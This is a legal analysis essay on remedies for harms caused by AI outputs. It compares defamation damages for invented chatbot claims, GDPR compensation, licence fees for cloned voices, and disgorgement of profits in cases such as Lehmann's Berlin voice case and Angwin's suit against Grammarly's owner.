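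When a newspaper prints a correction, at least some of the original readers see it. A provider that fixes its software does not normally tell the people who received the old answer, and the victim cannot write to them without knowing who they are. The fix may also be incomplete. Google says it acted quickly once it learned of Wolf River's problem, but PPC Land reported that a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the invented lawsuit on November 11, 2025.

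Starbuck first complained publicly about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot, in December 2023. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. Ten weeks later she wrote that she had tried to help but failed, and that she had submitted her resignation. He was still sending letters to Google's lawyers in August 2025.

A court can reduce an award for losses the victim could reasonably have avoided, so victims still need to seek corrections. It helps to keep a record of failed attempts, such as the assurances that did not save Wolf River's $150,000 contract.

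### Reputation and presumed damages

Reputation is what other people think of someone, so the best witnesses are people who now think less of the claimant, but few of them come forward. The common law dealt with this through presumed damages. For some accusations, such as a serious crime or dishonesty at work, a jury could assume harm and choose a sum without proof. American lawyers call such statements defamatory *per se*.

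The presumption can lead to large awards. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency told five subscribers that a Vermont builder was bankrupt. A teenage employee had confused the company with one of its former workers, a kind of mistake AI summaries now make. The jury awarded $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the US Supreme Court let the award stand.

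It did so because a confidential credit report was a private matter. On matters of public concern, the court's 1974 decision in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* allows presumed damages only if the claimant proves actual malice, the standard Starbuck already has to meet as a public figure. AI systems often invent crimes and lawsuits, which judges tend to treat as matters of public concern. The presumption is therefore hardest to use for some of the most damaging falsehoods. Wolf River has claimed presumed damages, but Google can argue that a suit by an attorney general is a matter of public concern.

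The radio host Mark Walters showed how badly a case can go without any proof of harm. ChatGPT's invented embezzlement accusation against him reached one reader, the journalist Fred Riehl, who had asked for a summary of a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 on three separate grounds, any one of which would have ended the case:

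- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen warnings about errors and knew that ChatGPT sometimes made things up, and the answer contained contradictions. The version he used also had a knowledge cutoff earlier than the lawsuit. Riehl himself doubted the answer from the start and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.
- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. He argued that releasing software known to make mistakes was itself negligent, but Cason replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it was. As a public figure he also had to prove actual malice, and he did not challenge OpenAI's expert, who described its efforts against errors as industry-leading.
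- **Damages.** Walters admitted under questioning that the answer had not harmed him. That rebutted any presumption of harm, and without actual malice he could not have had presumed damages anyway. Punitive damages also failed because he had never asked for a retraction, as Georgia law requires.

Commentators disagree about how far the first ground should reach. Clay Calvert, in a post for the Washington think tank AEI (2025), welcomed the ruling because it encourages companies to warn users and reduce errors. Eric Goldman pointed out in a post on his blog, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), that such cases are pointless if warnings are enough to defeat liability. Warnings are also far cheaper than better software, so a company that could rely on them would have less reason to pay for improvements.

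Other courts need not follow Cason. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) notes that the decision turned on Georgia law and American free speech principles. In Delaware, Adams held that a claimant need not prove that readers believed the statement, only that they would understand it as defamatory. She postponed ruling on Google's warnings because she had no evidence of what users had seen. Wolf River alleges that Google's notice appeared only after users clicked "Show more", and that it described the AI as experimental without saying that the answer could be false.

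### Distress

Claimants can prove distress with their own testimony, supported by evidence from relatives, messages written at the time and medical records. Distress will probably be the largest part of the claim for the women in the Grok cases, whose photographs became sexualised images. It has no market price, so awards for similar suffering can differ widely.

In cases about false statements, the court also has to decide whether distress is enough without proof of damage to reputation. In Starbuck's suit, Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where he lives, applied. Delaware recognises defamation *per se*, but Tennessee's Supreme Court abolished presumed damages in 1978. Google also argued that the suit failed because Starbuck had not described how his reputation suffered or given enough detail about his distress.

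Adams found that the claim survived under either state's law, so she did not have to choose between them. Tennessee no longer presumes harm, but a plaintiff can still prove it by showing humiliation or emotional distress, without any financial loss. Starbuck said he feared that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he had not committed. He also reported death threats and the arrest of a man who had threatened to kill him, and said that the assassination of the commentator Charlie Kirk had made his fear worse.

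It is easier to plead distress than to prove what caused it. Starbuck campaigns against corporate diversity programmes and already had enemies, so at trial Google can argue that the threats came from people who dislike his politics and never saw its summaries. A private person with no public opponents would find the cause easier to prove, but would probably have fewer witnesses.

Actual malice also affects how much Starbuck could win. He must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil claims. If he does, the Constitution no longer bars presumed and punitive damages, although Tennessee's own rule on presumed damages might still apply. Adams listed several kinds of evidence that can support malice, including invented sources and a refusal to correct a known error. The falsehoods Bard produced in 2023 may therefore help Starbuck prove what Google knew, even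 though he is not seeking damages for them.

### No American award so far

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have awarded damages for a chatbot's false statement. Walters lost, and Starbuck's case against Google and Wolf River's case are unfinished. Jeffery Battle, the aerospace educator whom Microsoft's Bing confused with a convicted terrorist, claimed $25 million, but the judge sent his case to arbitration, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Arbitration is private, so the public might never learn of an award.

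Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta settled in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser. Nina Brown, a media law professor at Syracuse University, told reporters she expects companies to settle the cases they might lose. If she is right, the strongest claims will settle for undisclosed sums, leaving courts to rule on the weakest. That would make it hard for the next victim, or an insurer, to judge what a claim is worth.

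### Loss of control over personal data

European law lets victims claim compensation without proving harm to their reputation. Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles anyone who suffers financial or other damage from a breach of the regulation to compensation from the organisation responsible for the data. False information about a real person counts as personal data, which the regulation requires to be accurate. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, the Norwegian whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, asked the regulator to impose a fine, but Article 82 would also let him sue for compensation.

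The EU's Court of Justice set out the basic test for compensation under EU data protection law in 2023. Austria's postal service had used software to estimate people's political leanings and had linked one man to a party he found offensive. It did not pass the estimate on, but he was upset and asked for €1,000. The court held that a claimant must prove a breach, damage and a causal link between them. It also held that national courts may not reject a claim because the distress was too minor. By contrast, when a violation of personality rights falls outside data protection law, German courts award money for distress only if the violation is serious.

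The Austrian could not point to any outside reader. This matters for victims of AI outputs because, in principle, a person who was the only one to see a chatbot's false answer about them could claim under Article 82, whereas a defamation claim would fail for lack of publication. They would still have to convince the court that they suffered.

The Court of Justice has since ruled that Article 82 compensates and does not punish, so the seriousness of the company's fault cannot raise the award. In 2024 it considered a case in which a Latvian consumer agency had published a video with a character imitating a well-known motoring journalist and kept it online after he objected. The first Latvian court ordered an apology and €100 in compensation, and the appeal court removed the €100. The Court of Justice held that an apology can be enough if it fully makes up for the harm.

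Germany's Federal Court of Justice held on November 18, 2024, that even a brief loss of control over personal data is damage in itself, without proof of misuse or fear. The case arose after strangers used Facebook's contact-search function to match telephone numbers to profiles, and data on about 533 million users appeared online in 2021. One user asked for at least €1,000. A regional court awarded him €250, but the appeal court in Cologne awarded him nothing because he had shown no real harm. The Federal Court of Justice sent the case back and indicated that about €100 would be reasonable for the loss of control alone. A claimant who also proves anxiety can receive more.

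The ruling fits a cloned voice fairly well, because a recording of a voice is personal data and the speaker loses control of it once somebody else builds a clone from it. It fits an invented murder conviction less well, because the victim never had control of that "information". Holmen would do better to rely on his distress and his fear that others had read the story. Companies like Wolf River cannot use Article 82, because the regulation protects only people.

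### What the new product liability rules cover

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, requires no proof of fault, but it compensates only certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destroyed or corrupted data that the victim did not use for work.

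A victim with one of these injuries can also recover the resulting financial losses. A woman who develops a diagnosed anxiety disorder after an image tool turns her photograph into a fake nude could claim for therapy and lost wages, if she proves that the tool was defective and caused the illness. Whether she gets anything for pain and suffering depends on her country's law.

Damage to reputation is not on the list. The directive's preamble also rules out claims based only on financial loss or a breach of privacy, so MacIsaac's lost concert would not qualify, nor would a performer's lost fees. If a chatbot invents dangerous medical advice and attributes it to a real doctor, a patient who follows it and falls ill might have a claim under the directive, but the doctor who loses patients would not. Even the patient's claim would be open to challenge, because the preamble excludes mere information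 from the definition of a product, and courts have not yet decided whether a chatbot's answer is mere information.

### Who does well and who gets almost nothing

Compensation for proven loss works best for people whose customers will say why they left. It also keeps awards in proportion to the harm. OpenAI owed nothing for an answer that one sceptical journalist checked within 90 minutes, while Google could owe millions if its summaries drove away Wolf River's customers. A company that expected to pay for proven losses would have the most reason to prevent errors that destroy people's livelihoods, such as invented convictions.

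But under the same rule, someone who harms a low earner pays little. If an AI output falsely says that a surgeon and a cleaner have criminal convictions, and each loses a year's work, the surgeon receives a far larger award. Retired people and carers may have no earnings to lose. An advertiser may make a fortune from a cloned voice even though the voice's owner can't prove that she lost anything.

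The job applicant who was politely rejected is worse off than any of them. She may have lost a career because of a false answer she never heard about. If she later finds the answer, a German court might award her €100 plus something for her distress, while an American court might award her nothing.

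## Charging the fee a licence would have cost

A voice actor whose voice is cloned for an advertisement often cannot name one job she lost because of it. Under the licence analogy, she does not have to prove such a loss, and the defendant owes the fee that reasonable parties would have agreed. German courts have applied this method to portraits since 1956, and in August 2025 a Berlin court applied it to an AI-generated voice.

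### How the German claim works

German law lets a person claim the licence fee through unjust enrichment or damages. Under section 812 of the Civil Code, anyone who gains something at another person's expense without legal grounds must give it back. An advertiser that has already used someone's face cannot return the use, so section 818 requires it to pay what the use was worth, even if it acted carefully. To claim damages under section 823, the person must show intent or negligence, but can also sue people who gained nothing.

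The choice between an enrichment claim and a damages claim mattered in the *Marlene Dietrich Case* (1999), decided by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A company producing a musical about the actress, staged the year after she died, let Fiat sell a special "Marlene" car with her picture and signature. By the time of the judgment the company no longer existed. Dietrich's daughter had no enrichment claim against its manager, because the benefit had gone to the company. But he had arranged the deals without asking her, so he owed damages personally. The founder of a failed AI start-up could be liable in the same way.

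The judges listed the voice among the personal features that can have considerable economic value. They held that a claimant must show a serious violation to get money for distress, but not to claim for a financial interest. In a financial claim, she may choose between her actual loss, the licence fee and the wrongdoer's profit, and she can demand information about sales before choosing.

The judge then estimates the fee from all the relevant circumstances, such as the person's fame, the reach of the use and how long it lasted. The IPKat's *Germany's Federal Court of Justice gives weight to celebrity consent* (2021) describes a 2015 Facebook post in which an online TV guide showed four television presenters, wrote that one of them was retiring because of cancer, and linked to its own site. The quiz host Günther Jauch, who was pictured but was not the one who was ill, asked for at least €20,000,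 and the Federal Court of Justice accepted that figure in January 2021. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, his exceptional popularity and the false link to cancer both counted towards the amount. A celebrity would presumably charge more to appear beside such a rumour, so the false link can be treated as part of the price. Including it also lets a judge add compensation for the offence without saying so.

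Defendants often object that the claimant lost no fee because they would never have agreed to the use. The car rental company Sixt made this argument after it ran an advertisement showing 16 members of the German government. It had crossed out the face of Oskar Lafontaine, who had just resigned as finance minister, and joked that it also leased cars to employees on probation. Sixt argued that he could not have sold his picture, since the constitution bars ministers from other paid work. The Bundesgerichtshof (2006) rejected the argument because a company that uses a picture commercially shows that it attaches an economic value to it, and has to pay that value. The payment compensates the person for a decision that was theirs to make, and does not imply that they consented.

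Lafontaine still lost the €100,000 that the lower courts had awarded him, because the advertisement was a satirical comment on a current event and therefore lawful. The fee is due only if the use was unlawful.

### The Berlin voice case in figures

Manfred Lehmann is the German dubbing voice of Bruce Willis. The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* recounts how a YouTuber used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos mocking the government. At the end of each, he pointed viewers to his online shop, which sold "Woke Zero" T-shirts. Some commenters recognised the voice, and a few named Lehmann. When Lehmann's lawyer wrote to him in September 2023, the YouTuber signed a promise to stop but refused to pay. On August 20, 2025, the regional court LG Berlin II (2025) ordered him to pay on the basis of unjust enrichment.

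| Step | Amount | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lehmann's minimum for an advertisement with pictures, limited use | about €1,800 | Testimony of a man who had found him work for years |
| Fee for one video, with 190,000 subscribers and no time limit | €2,000 | The court's estimate |
| Two videos | €4,000 | 2 × €2,000 |
| Lawyer's work before the suit | €1,155.80 | €1,088.60 for the first letter and €67.20 for later work |
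| Total before interest and the costs of the trial | €5,155.80 | |

The adjustment from €1,800 to €2,000 looks small for a large channel and a use with no end date, but Lehmann had asked for €2,000 per video, his usual fee, and a German civil court cannot award more than the claimant requests. The judges wrote of "at least" that sum, so anyone citing the case as a price for voice clones should treat €2,000 as a minimum. A claimant who is unsure of the value can ask the court to set a reasonable sum instead.

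The court found the violation serious because viewers might think Lehmann agreed with the channel's politics, and because the voice was not labelled as artificial. Neither point changed the fee, although a harmful association had counted towards the fee in Jauch's case. Because the claim was capped at €2,000, the judges did not need to decide whether such an association should count here too.

Buying the voice did not help the YouTuber, because nobody suggested that Lehmann had given the seller permission. Lehmann did not sue the seller, which kept its income. The seller would have needed a much broader licence than the YouTuber, who needed one for two videos. A company that offers a cloned voice to every subscriber needs permission for an unknown number of uses, many of which the actor would dislike. Reasonable parties would have agreed a far higher fee for that, so courts using the licence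 analogy could make their largest awards against voice companies. No German court appears to have tested this yet.

The lawyers Dittl and Arndt point out in *The individual voice in the crosshairs of Artificial Intelligence* that the court said little about whose voice viewers hear. It reasoned that Germans know Willis is dubbed and will think of the dubbing actor. But an advertiser might clone the voice to borrow the appeal of Willis, or of the policeman he plays in *Die Hard*. More than one person could then ask for a fee, and a court would have to decide whether the advertiser owes one licence fee or several.

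### Endorsement fees in England

English law has no general right in one's face or voice, so the racing driver Eddie Irvine sued the radio station Talk Radio for passing off. In 1999 the station had bought a photograph of him holding a mobile phone and replaced the phone with a radio bearing its logo. It sent leaflets with the picture to just under 1,000 potential advertisers. The trial judge thought a reasonable company would have paid about £2 per leaflet and awarded £2,000.

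In *Irvine & Ors v TalkSport Ltd* (2003), the Court of Appeal raised the damages to £25,000. The court asked what the station would have had to pay to do lawfully what it did unlawfully, regardless of what it could afford. Irvine had testified that his minimum fee was about £25,000, none of his endorsement deals that year was worth less, and the station had not challenged this evidence. The small size of the mailing would have reduced the fee only if there had been proof that he charged less for small campaigns.

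The difference was worth far more to Irvine than £23,000, because the appeal also relieved him of a large costs bill. The station had offered £5,000 to settle, and because the original £2,000 award was lower than that, he faced costs estimated at £300,000, according to the Irish Examiner's *Eddie Irvine wins damages case*. In England, a claimant who guesses the fee wrongly can lose much more than the fee. A €4,000 claim is much safer to bring in Germany, where lawyers' fees are tied to the amount in dispute.

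English courts use the same idea for other kinds of property. In an old example, a man takes a horse from a livery stable without permission, rides it and returns it unharmed. He still owes the price of hiring it, even if the horse would otherwise have stood idle. The court imagines a bargain between a willing buyer and a willing seller, so it does not matter that the real owner would have refused.

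It is less clear whether this helps someone whose contract a voice company has broken. In the UK Supreme Court's *Morris-Garner and another v One Step (Support) Ltd* (2018), a woman had sold her shares in a business supporting young people leaving care. She and a colleague had promised not to compete with the business for three years, but they competed through a rival company, which they later sold for £12.8 million. The lower courts allowed the original business to claim whatever it could reasonably have charged to release them from the promise. The Supreme Court disagreed and sent the case back for a calculation of the profits the business had lost. A court can award an imagined release fee, which lawyers call negotiating damages, when the broken promise protected a valuable asset such as land, confidential information or intellectual property, but a promise not to compete doesn't count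 as such an asset.

Suppose an English actor sells recordings of her voice for research only, as Paul Lehrman thought he was doing when Lovo obtained his, and the buyer clones her voice. The actor would argue that the restriction protected a valuable asset, the commercial use of her voice. The buyer would answer that English law doesn't recognise a voice as property and that she must prove she lost work. The actor seems to have the stronger argument, particularly if she owns rights in the recordings, but the Supreme Court's wording could support either side.

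### Market value in the United States

American juries in publicity cases often award the fair market value of the identity used, and they can add other losses to it. Tom Waits, a singer who refused on principle to appear in commercials, sued the snack maker Frito-Lay after it hired a man to imitate his voice. In 1992 a federal appeal court upheld awards of $100,000 for the value of his services, $200,000 for hurt feelings, $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and future publicity value, and $2 million in punitive damages. The market price was less than a twentieth of the total, and his refusal to do commercials did not reduce the award.

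In 2015 a Chicago jury awarded Michael Jordan $8.9 million because a supermarket chain had used his name on a single magazine page with a steak coupon. His witnesses had valued the use at about $10 million, based on his large endorsement deals. As with Irvine, the dispute was whether someone who sells only large deals would have charged less for a small one. LeBron James's lawyers, who say he usually charges tens of millions, will probably make Jordan's argument against the betting app Bron.

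### Current prices for a digital replica

Most claimants have no history of endorsement deals and need a benchmark from somewhere else. The best published rates come from collective agreements between the US performers' union SAG-AFTRA and the Joint Policy Committee, which negotiates for advertisers and agencies. The committee's *AI and Dynamic Audio Commercial Waiver* (2026) sets rates from April 2026 to March 2027 for audio advertisements that use an AI copy of a performer's voice and that software adapts to the listener's location or the weather. For each advertisement, the producer pays one session fee of $600.60, even if nobody records anything new, and then a fee for the period of use.

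| Period of online use | Use fee | Total with session fee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | $521.92 | $1,122.52 |
| 8 weeks | $626.31 | $1,226.91 |
| 13 weeks | $835.08 | $1,435.68 |
| 6 months | $1,138.74 | $1,739.34 |
| 1 year | $1,670.15 | $2,270.75 |

The producer also pays contributions to the performer's health and retirement plans. Adapting the advertisement with the replica costs another half session fee, or $300.30. The producer needs the performer's written consent. The rates are the same whatever recordings the producer used to build the replica, which suits cloning cases well because the defendant usually worked from old recordings.

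Advertisements with a visible performer cost more. Under SAG-AFTRA's *2025 Commercials Contracts* (2025), an advertiser that generates a performance with a digital replica must pay one and a half times the session fee plus the full fees for use. The fee for a year of streaming is $10,000 for a leading on-camera performer. An actor whose face appears in an AI-made streaming advertisement could cite that fee as the minimum a lawful advertiser would have paid.

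These are minimum rates for professionals, so they are little help in pricing a famous voice. Prices for celebrity clones are mostly in private contracts, so courts will rely on agents, as the Berlin court did. English judges also accept a going rate only if the deals behind it resemble the hypothetical licence. By that standard, the $1,200 that Lehrman received from Lovo's intermediary is a poor guide, because he was not licensing his voice for Lovo's customers to use.

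Settlements are also unreliable evidence of what a licence would have cost. The Bundesgerichtshof warned in *Bemessung der Vergütung einer Lizenz im Nachlizensierungsvertrag* (2020), a copyright case, that a fee agreed after an infringement usually pays for more than future use. An AI company that signs a licence with an actor who has threatened to sue is also paying to avoid the lawsuit. Claimants who cite such deals will have to separate that payment from the price of the licence.

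### Prices that the imitators set themselves

Synthetic voices cost a few dollars a month. A defendant could argue that this is now the market price and that it owes the actor a share of one subscription. If courts accepted that argument, companies that clone voices without permission would set the compensation for their own wrongs, and they would owe less as they sold more.

The Berlin judges ignored what the YouTuber had paid for his software and started from Lehmann's rates for human work. That seems right, because a software subscription does not include the actor's permission. The German test measures the objective value of the right the defendant took, which the Bundesgerichtshof (2021) defined in a trade mark case as the reasonable and usual fee for a licence. The union agreements support the same approach, since SAG-AFTRA bargained to stop advertisers from saving money by using synthetic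 performers.

This protection may weaken with time. If advertisers stop booking ordinary actors because clones are cheap, the minimum fee an agent can testify to may be lower in 2030 than in 2025. English courts normally assess the hypothetical licence fee as of the date of the wrong, so later claimants would receive the lower amount. They could rely on their rates from before clones spread, but would then have to prove that unlawful copying caused those rates to fall, and lawful synthetic voices will have caused part of the drop.

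### People with no price

Passing off protects a trader's goodwill, so a private person in England whose voice is used in an advertisement would probably have no claim to an endorsement fee. German law is more generous in principle, because the advertiser's use of the voice shows that it had value to them. A German court could award what an unknown speaker would have earned, perhaps about the union minimum.

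She would still need somebody to recognise her. For a picture, German law requires only that other people can tell who it is, so a few friends may be enough. The Berlin judges looked for confusion among a significant part of the videos' audience, and hardly anyone in a national audience would recognise the voice of a nurse from Kassel. They also wrote about the well-known voices of celebrities and their dubbing actors. The law firm Härting expects that courts may treat a voice differently if nobody can connect it with a known person.

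A valid claim can be worth very little when a product uses many people at once. If Grammarly had agreed to share a tenth of its $12 monthly price equally among 300 experts named in its writing tool, each would have earned 0.4 cents a month per subscriber. With 50,000 subscribers, that is $200 a month each, which is a sensible royalty but too little to pay a lawyer.

### Uses that nobody would sell

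In the 1950s a German manufacturer advertised a sexual tonic with a poster of a real amateur show-jumper, the co-owner of a brewery, without his permission. The appeal court awarded him DM 10,000 as a notional licence fee. The Bundesgerichtshof (1958) called this basis absurd because it implied that he would have accepted ridicule for enough money. It upheld the DM 10,000 award, but as compensation for the humiliation.

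The 2006 decision on Lafontaine removed part of this reasoning, because a fee no longer implies that the claimant would have agreed. A licence fee is still the wrong measure for someone whose photograph an AI tool has turned into a sexual image. If the court looked at what models earn for such pictures, the award could be small and would treat her as if she worked in that trade. In England, Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones received £14,600, mostly for distress and wasted costs, after the magazine *Hello!* published unauthorised photographs of their wedding. The barristers' chambers 5RB raised the same doubt there, commenting that a notional fee hardly suits a person who never wanted any of the material published.

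Some cases call for both a licence fee and damages for distress. The influencer who accuses EBY of posting a partly nude deepfake of her had agreed to be its brand ambassador, so she has a price for advertising as well as a claim for humiliation. In the Marlene Dietrich judgment, the court treated financial and personal interests as separate, so a German claimant can argue for both awards. The judge would have to avoid counting the humiliation in the distress award and again as a reason for a higher fee.

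### When asking costs as much as being caught

The figures in Lehmann's case illustrate the objection that a bare licence fee makes infringing no more expensive than asking permission. A licence would have cost the YouTuber €4,000, if Lehmann had agreed. Instead he had to pay €5,155.80 plus the costs of the trial, which might have added €3,000. If that guess is about right, not asking saves him money whenever the chance of having to pay is below 49%. That chance is probably much lower for most people who clone a voice for a small channel.

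German courts don't really deny this. In 1958 the Federal Court of Justice said the aim was to leave the defendant no better off than if he had received permission. A regional court gave the same explanation in a later case recorded in the legal database Lexploria. The fee returns a value to its owner, and on this view punishment is left to other parts of the law.

Courts could still set the fee more realistically. A licence normally limits how long the advertiser may use the work and lets the actor reject a script. Somebody who takes a voice without asking has neither limit, and reasonable parties would agree a higher fee for that freedom. The licence period can affect the fee even when the advertiser removes the work promptly. In an English copyright case in the National Archives, one issue was whether a five-day infringement calls for a five-day licence or for the period the parties would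 have negotiated. The shortest period under the SAG-AFTRA rates is four weeks, which costs about half as much as a year. If a court applied that four-week minimum, an advertiser that removed a cloned voice after five days would owe at least $1,122.52.

A surcharge is the more direct answer. German courts often double the fee for a photograph when the user has left out the photographer's name, and LG Düsseldorf (2021) awarded €1,830 in a dispute over such a credit. The extra sum compensates the photographer for lost publicity. Lehmann had the opposite complaint, since viewers credited him with work he had not done, but a false credit can also lose an actor bookings, so the comparison has some force. GEMA, the German music royalty society, may charge double for unlicensed public performances because it has to pay people to find them. A voice actors' union that searched for clones could make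 a similar case.

German courts have otherwise refused to add a general penalty to the licence fee. EU law leaves legislators more room. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice accepted a Polish rule that let copyright owners claim twice the usual fee without proving their actual loss. If Germany had such a rule for voices, the YouTuber would have owed about €12,156, using the same guess for trial costs. Skipping permission would then have saved him money on average only if his chance of having to pay had been below 33%.

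Doubling the fee affects a large company much less. Two years of union fees for an AI voice advertisement come to about $4,500, which a national advertiser would hardly notice if the voice had increased its sales by a million dollars. Against such a defendant, a claimant would do better to ask for the profit.

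## Taking the wrongdoer's profit

Disgorgement can take the whole profit from a company that would hardly notice a licence fee. The award may far exceed the victim's loss, so most legal systems reserve disgorgement for defendants who knew or should have known they were doing wrong. The claimant has to show which part of the profit came from the wrong, which is hard when a real person's name is one small part of a subscription product.

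### What the defendant must have known

California has the clearest rule. Under section 3344 of its Civil Code, anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice or likeness to sell something without consent owes compensation, plus any profits from the use that the compensation doesn't cover. The claimant need only prove the gross revenue attributable to the use. The defendant must then prove any expenses it wants to subtract, so poor records can increase what it owes. The NO FAKES bill contains a similar clause.

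Awards of profits can be large. Nestlé put a photograph of the model Russell Christoff on jars of Taster's Choice coffee without his consent. In 2005 a Los Angeles jury awarded him $330,000 for his loss and about $15.3 million in profits, which was 5% of what the brand had earned from 1997 to 2003. Higher courts overturned the judgment in a dispute over whether he had sued in time. Suing also carries a financial risk, because the loser under section 3344 pays the winner's lawyers. The singer Kierin Kirby had to pay the games company Sega $608,000 after the courts held that a video game character she said was based on her differed enough from her to be protected as free speech.

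Elsewhere in the United States, claimants can turn to the general law of restitution, which the American Law Institute, a private body of judges and lawyers, summarised in 2011. Under that summary, a "conscious wrongdoer" must give up the net profit. This means someone who knows they are violating another person's rights, or who goes ahead despite a known risk of doing so. A company whose lawyers warned it about publicity rights before a launch would probably count as one, even if it hoped the lawyers were wrong. Careless defendants normally owe only market value.

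New York law gives claimants less, because its publicity statute has no profits clause. Judges there usually hold that the statute replaces any general claim for unjust enrichment over a name or voice. Tushnet notes that the actors suing the voice company Lovo also pleaded unjust enrichment, but it was not among the claims that survived.

Under section 687(2) of the German Civil Code, anyone who treats another person's affairs as their own, knowing they have no right to, must hand over everything they gained. The Berlin YouTuber who bought a clone of Manfred Lehmann's voice could have denied knowing they had no right to use it. But a claimant can also choose the wrongdoer's profit as the measure of ordinary damages, for which negligence is enough.

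German courts also use profit to set awards for distress. In 1992 the magazine *Bunte* printed an "exclusive" interview with Princess Caroline of Monaco that had never taken place. A Hamburg court awarded her DM 30,000. In 1994 the Federal Court of Justice held that when a publisher deliberately exploits someone's personality to sell copies, the award must be large enough to deter it. Judges should therefore count the profit as one factor, but not award all of it. The Hamburg court then awarded DM 180,000. This method avoids most of the work of calculating profits, but neither side can predict the award. It also fits an AI system's accidental inventions poorly, because the ruling dealt with a publisher that had made up an interview on purpose.

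Swiss law goes further. Under Article 28a of the Civil Code, victims of an injury to personality can claim the defendant's profit if the defendant acted in bad faith. In a 2006 case about tabloid articles on the father of the tennis player Patty Schnyder, the Federal Supreme Court did not require proof that a particular article had sold extra copies. It was enough that the publisher had designed the coverage to support sales, and a judge could estimate the amount. In January 2025 a first-instance court in Zug ordered the publisher Ringier to pay the former politician Jolanda Spiess-Hegglin about CHF 310,000 for four articles. The ruling was open to appeal.

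In England, claimants in passing off can choose an account of profits (disgorgement) instead of damages, but libel claimants cannot. The account covers only profit from the deception, and usually only what the defendant earned after learning of the wrong. When one London pizza restaurant sued another over a similar name, the trial judge limited the account to profit from customers who had confused the two, though an appeal court later found no passing off. In the *Hello!* wedding photographs case, the Court of Appeal said that Michael Douglas and Catherine Zeta-Jones could have claimed the magazine's profit if it had made one.

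### The claims against Grammarly's owner

Superhuman Platform, the San Francisco company formerly called Grammarly, launched its "Expert Review" tool in August 2025. Customers who pasted in a draft saw comments such as "Sharpen the opening" under the names of real writers. One was the journalist Julia Angwin, who found out from a newsletter by another journalist, Casey Newton. Two days later, on March 11, 2026, she sued in federal court in New York on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name the tool had used without consent. The *Class Action Complaint* (2026) contains four claims.

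| Claim | Knowledge required? | Route to Superhuman's profit |
|---|---|---|
| California's judge-made right of publicity | No | No express rule; Angwin asks for restitution |
| California Civil Code, section 3344 | Yes | Attributable revenue minus proven expenses |
| New York Civil Rights Law, sections 50 and 51 | Only for punitive damages | None |
| Unjust enrichment, as an alternative | Depends on the state | Angwin asks for "all revenues, earnings, and profits" |

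Angwin's lawyers quote section 3344 through its sentence on damages but omit the sentence on profits. They ask for disgorgement only under unjust enrichment, a weak claim in New York. This may not hurt her, because federal judges can award relief that a claimant is entitled to but did not request.

Angwin's home state may matter more. Most courts apply the publicity law of the state where the person lives, according to the lawyer Schneider (2026), in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*. Angwin lives in New York. Her lawyers argue that California law applies because Superhuman built the tool at its headquarters there and she has often worked in the state. If that argument fails, she could lose the profits claim while a Californian in the same class keeps it. The judge might then split the class or refuse to certify a single nationwide one.

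The other dispute is about what the company knew. Newton thinks Grammarly curated a list of real people. Superhuman's chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, told The Verge in *Confronting the CEO of the AI company that impersonated me* that the names came from popular language models, and that a product manager and a couple of engineers had built the feature. If he is right, perhaps nobody at the company chose Angwin. But the team knew that the tool would display real names and had nobody's permission. That looks like a known risk, though section 3344 might require more.

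Mehrotra says the claims have no merit, because the tool credited published work, linked to it and disclosed that the experts were not involved. Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will and I hate it*, found a disclaimer a few hundred words down a support page. The company first let experts opt out by email, then withdrew the tool. Mehrotra says it decided to withdraw the tool well before the lawsuit, while Schneider dates the shutdown to the day Angwin sued. Any revenue earned after the first complaints would be easiest to link to knowing use.

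Judge John Koeltl, who has the case, does not appear to have ruled on the claims yet. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists only coverage of the March filing.

### How much of a subscription comes from the names

Judge Koeltl is very unlikely to award "all revenues", because Grammarly's customers also paid for grammar correction, plagiarism checks and rewriting. Angwin's lawyers cite the company's claim to earn $700 million a year, but the market research firm Sacra estimates in *Grammarly* that the company had reached that rate by May 2025, three months before Expert Review existed.

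There is little law on how to divide the revenue. The next calculation uses the tool's actual $12 monthly price and its roughly seven months on sale, but every other figure is invented. Suppose a million customers paid for all seven months, which makes $84 million. Suppose also that half of the feature's appeal came from the names and half from the feedback itself, that direct costs took 20% of revenue, and that 300 people share the result equally.

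| Method for finding the feature's revenue | Feature's revenue | Names' half | After costs | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of twelve tools, so a twelfth | $7,000,000 | $3,500,000 | $2,800,000 | $9,333 |
| 0.5% of everything customers clicked on | $420,000 | $210,000 | $168,000 | $560 |
| 2,000 customers who paid only because of it | $168,000 | $84,000 | $67,200 | $224 |

The top figure is about 42 times the bottom one for the same sales. The top row has some factual basis, since Newton counted about a dozen tools in the paid plan. But equal shares give every tool the same credit regardless of use, and Mehrotra calls this one "fairly buried", with very little usage. Clicks show what customers used, which may differ from what they paid for. The bottom row comes closest to answering the real question, which is how much less Grammarly would have earned without the feature. It also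 needs the most evidence, such as a survey of customers or a comparison of sign-ups and cancellations before and after the launch. Mehrotra says the company logged every interaction and expects to have to produce the logs.

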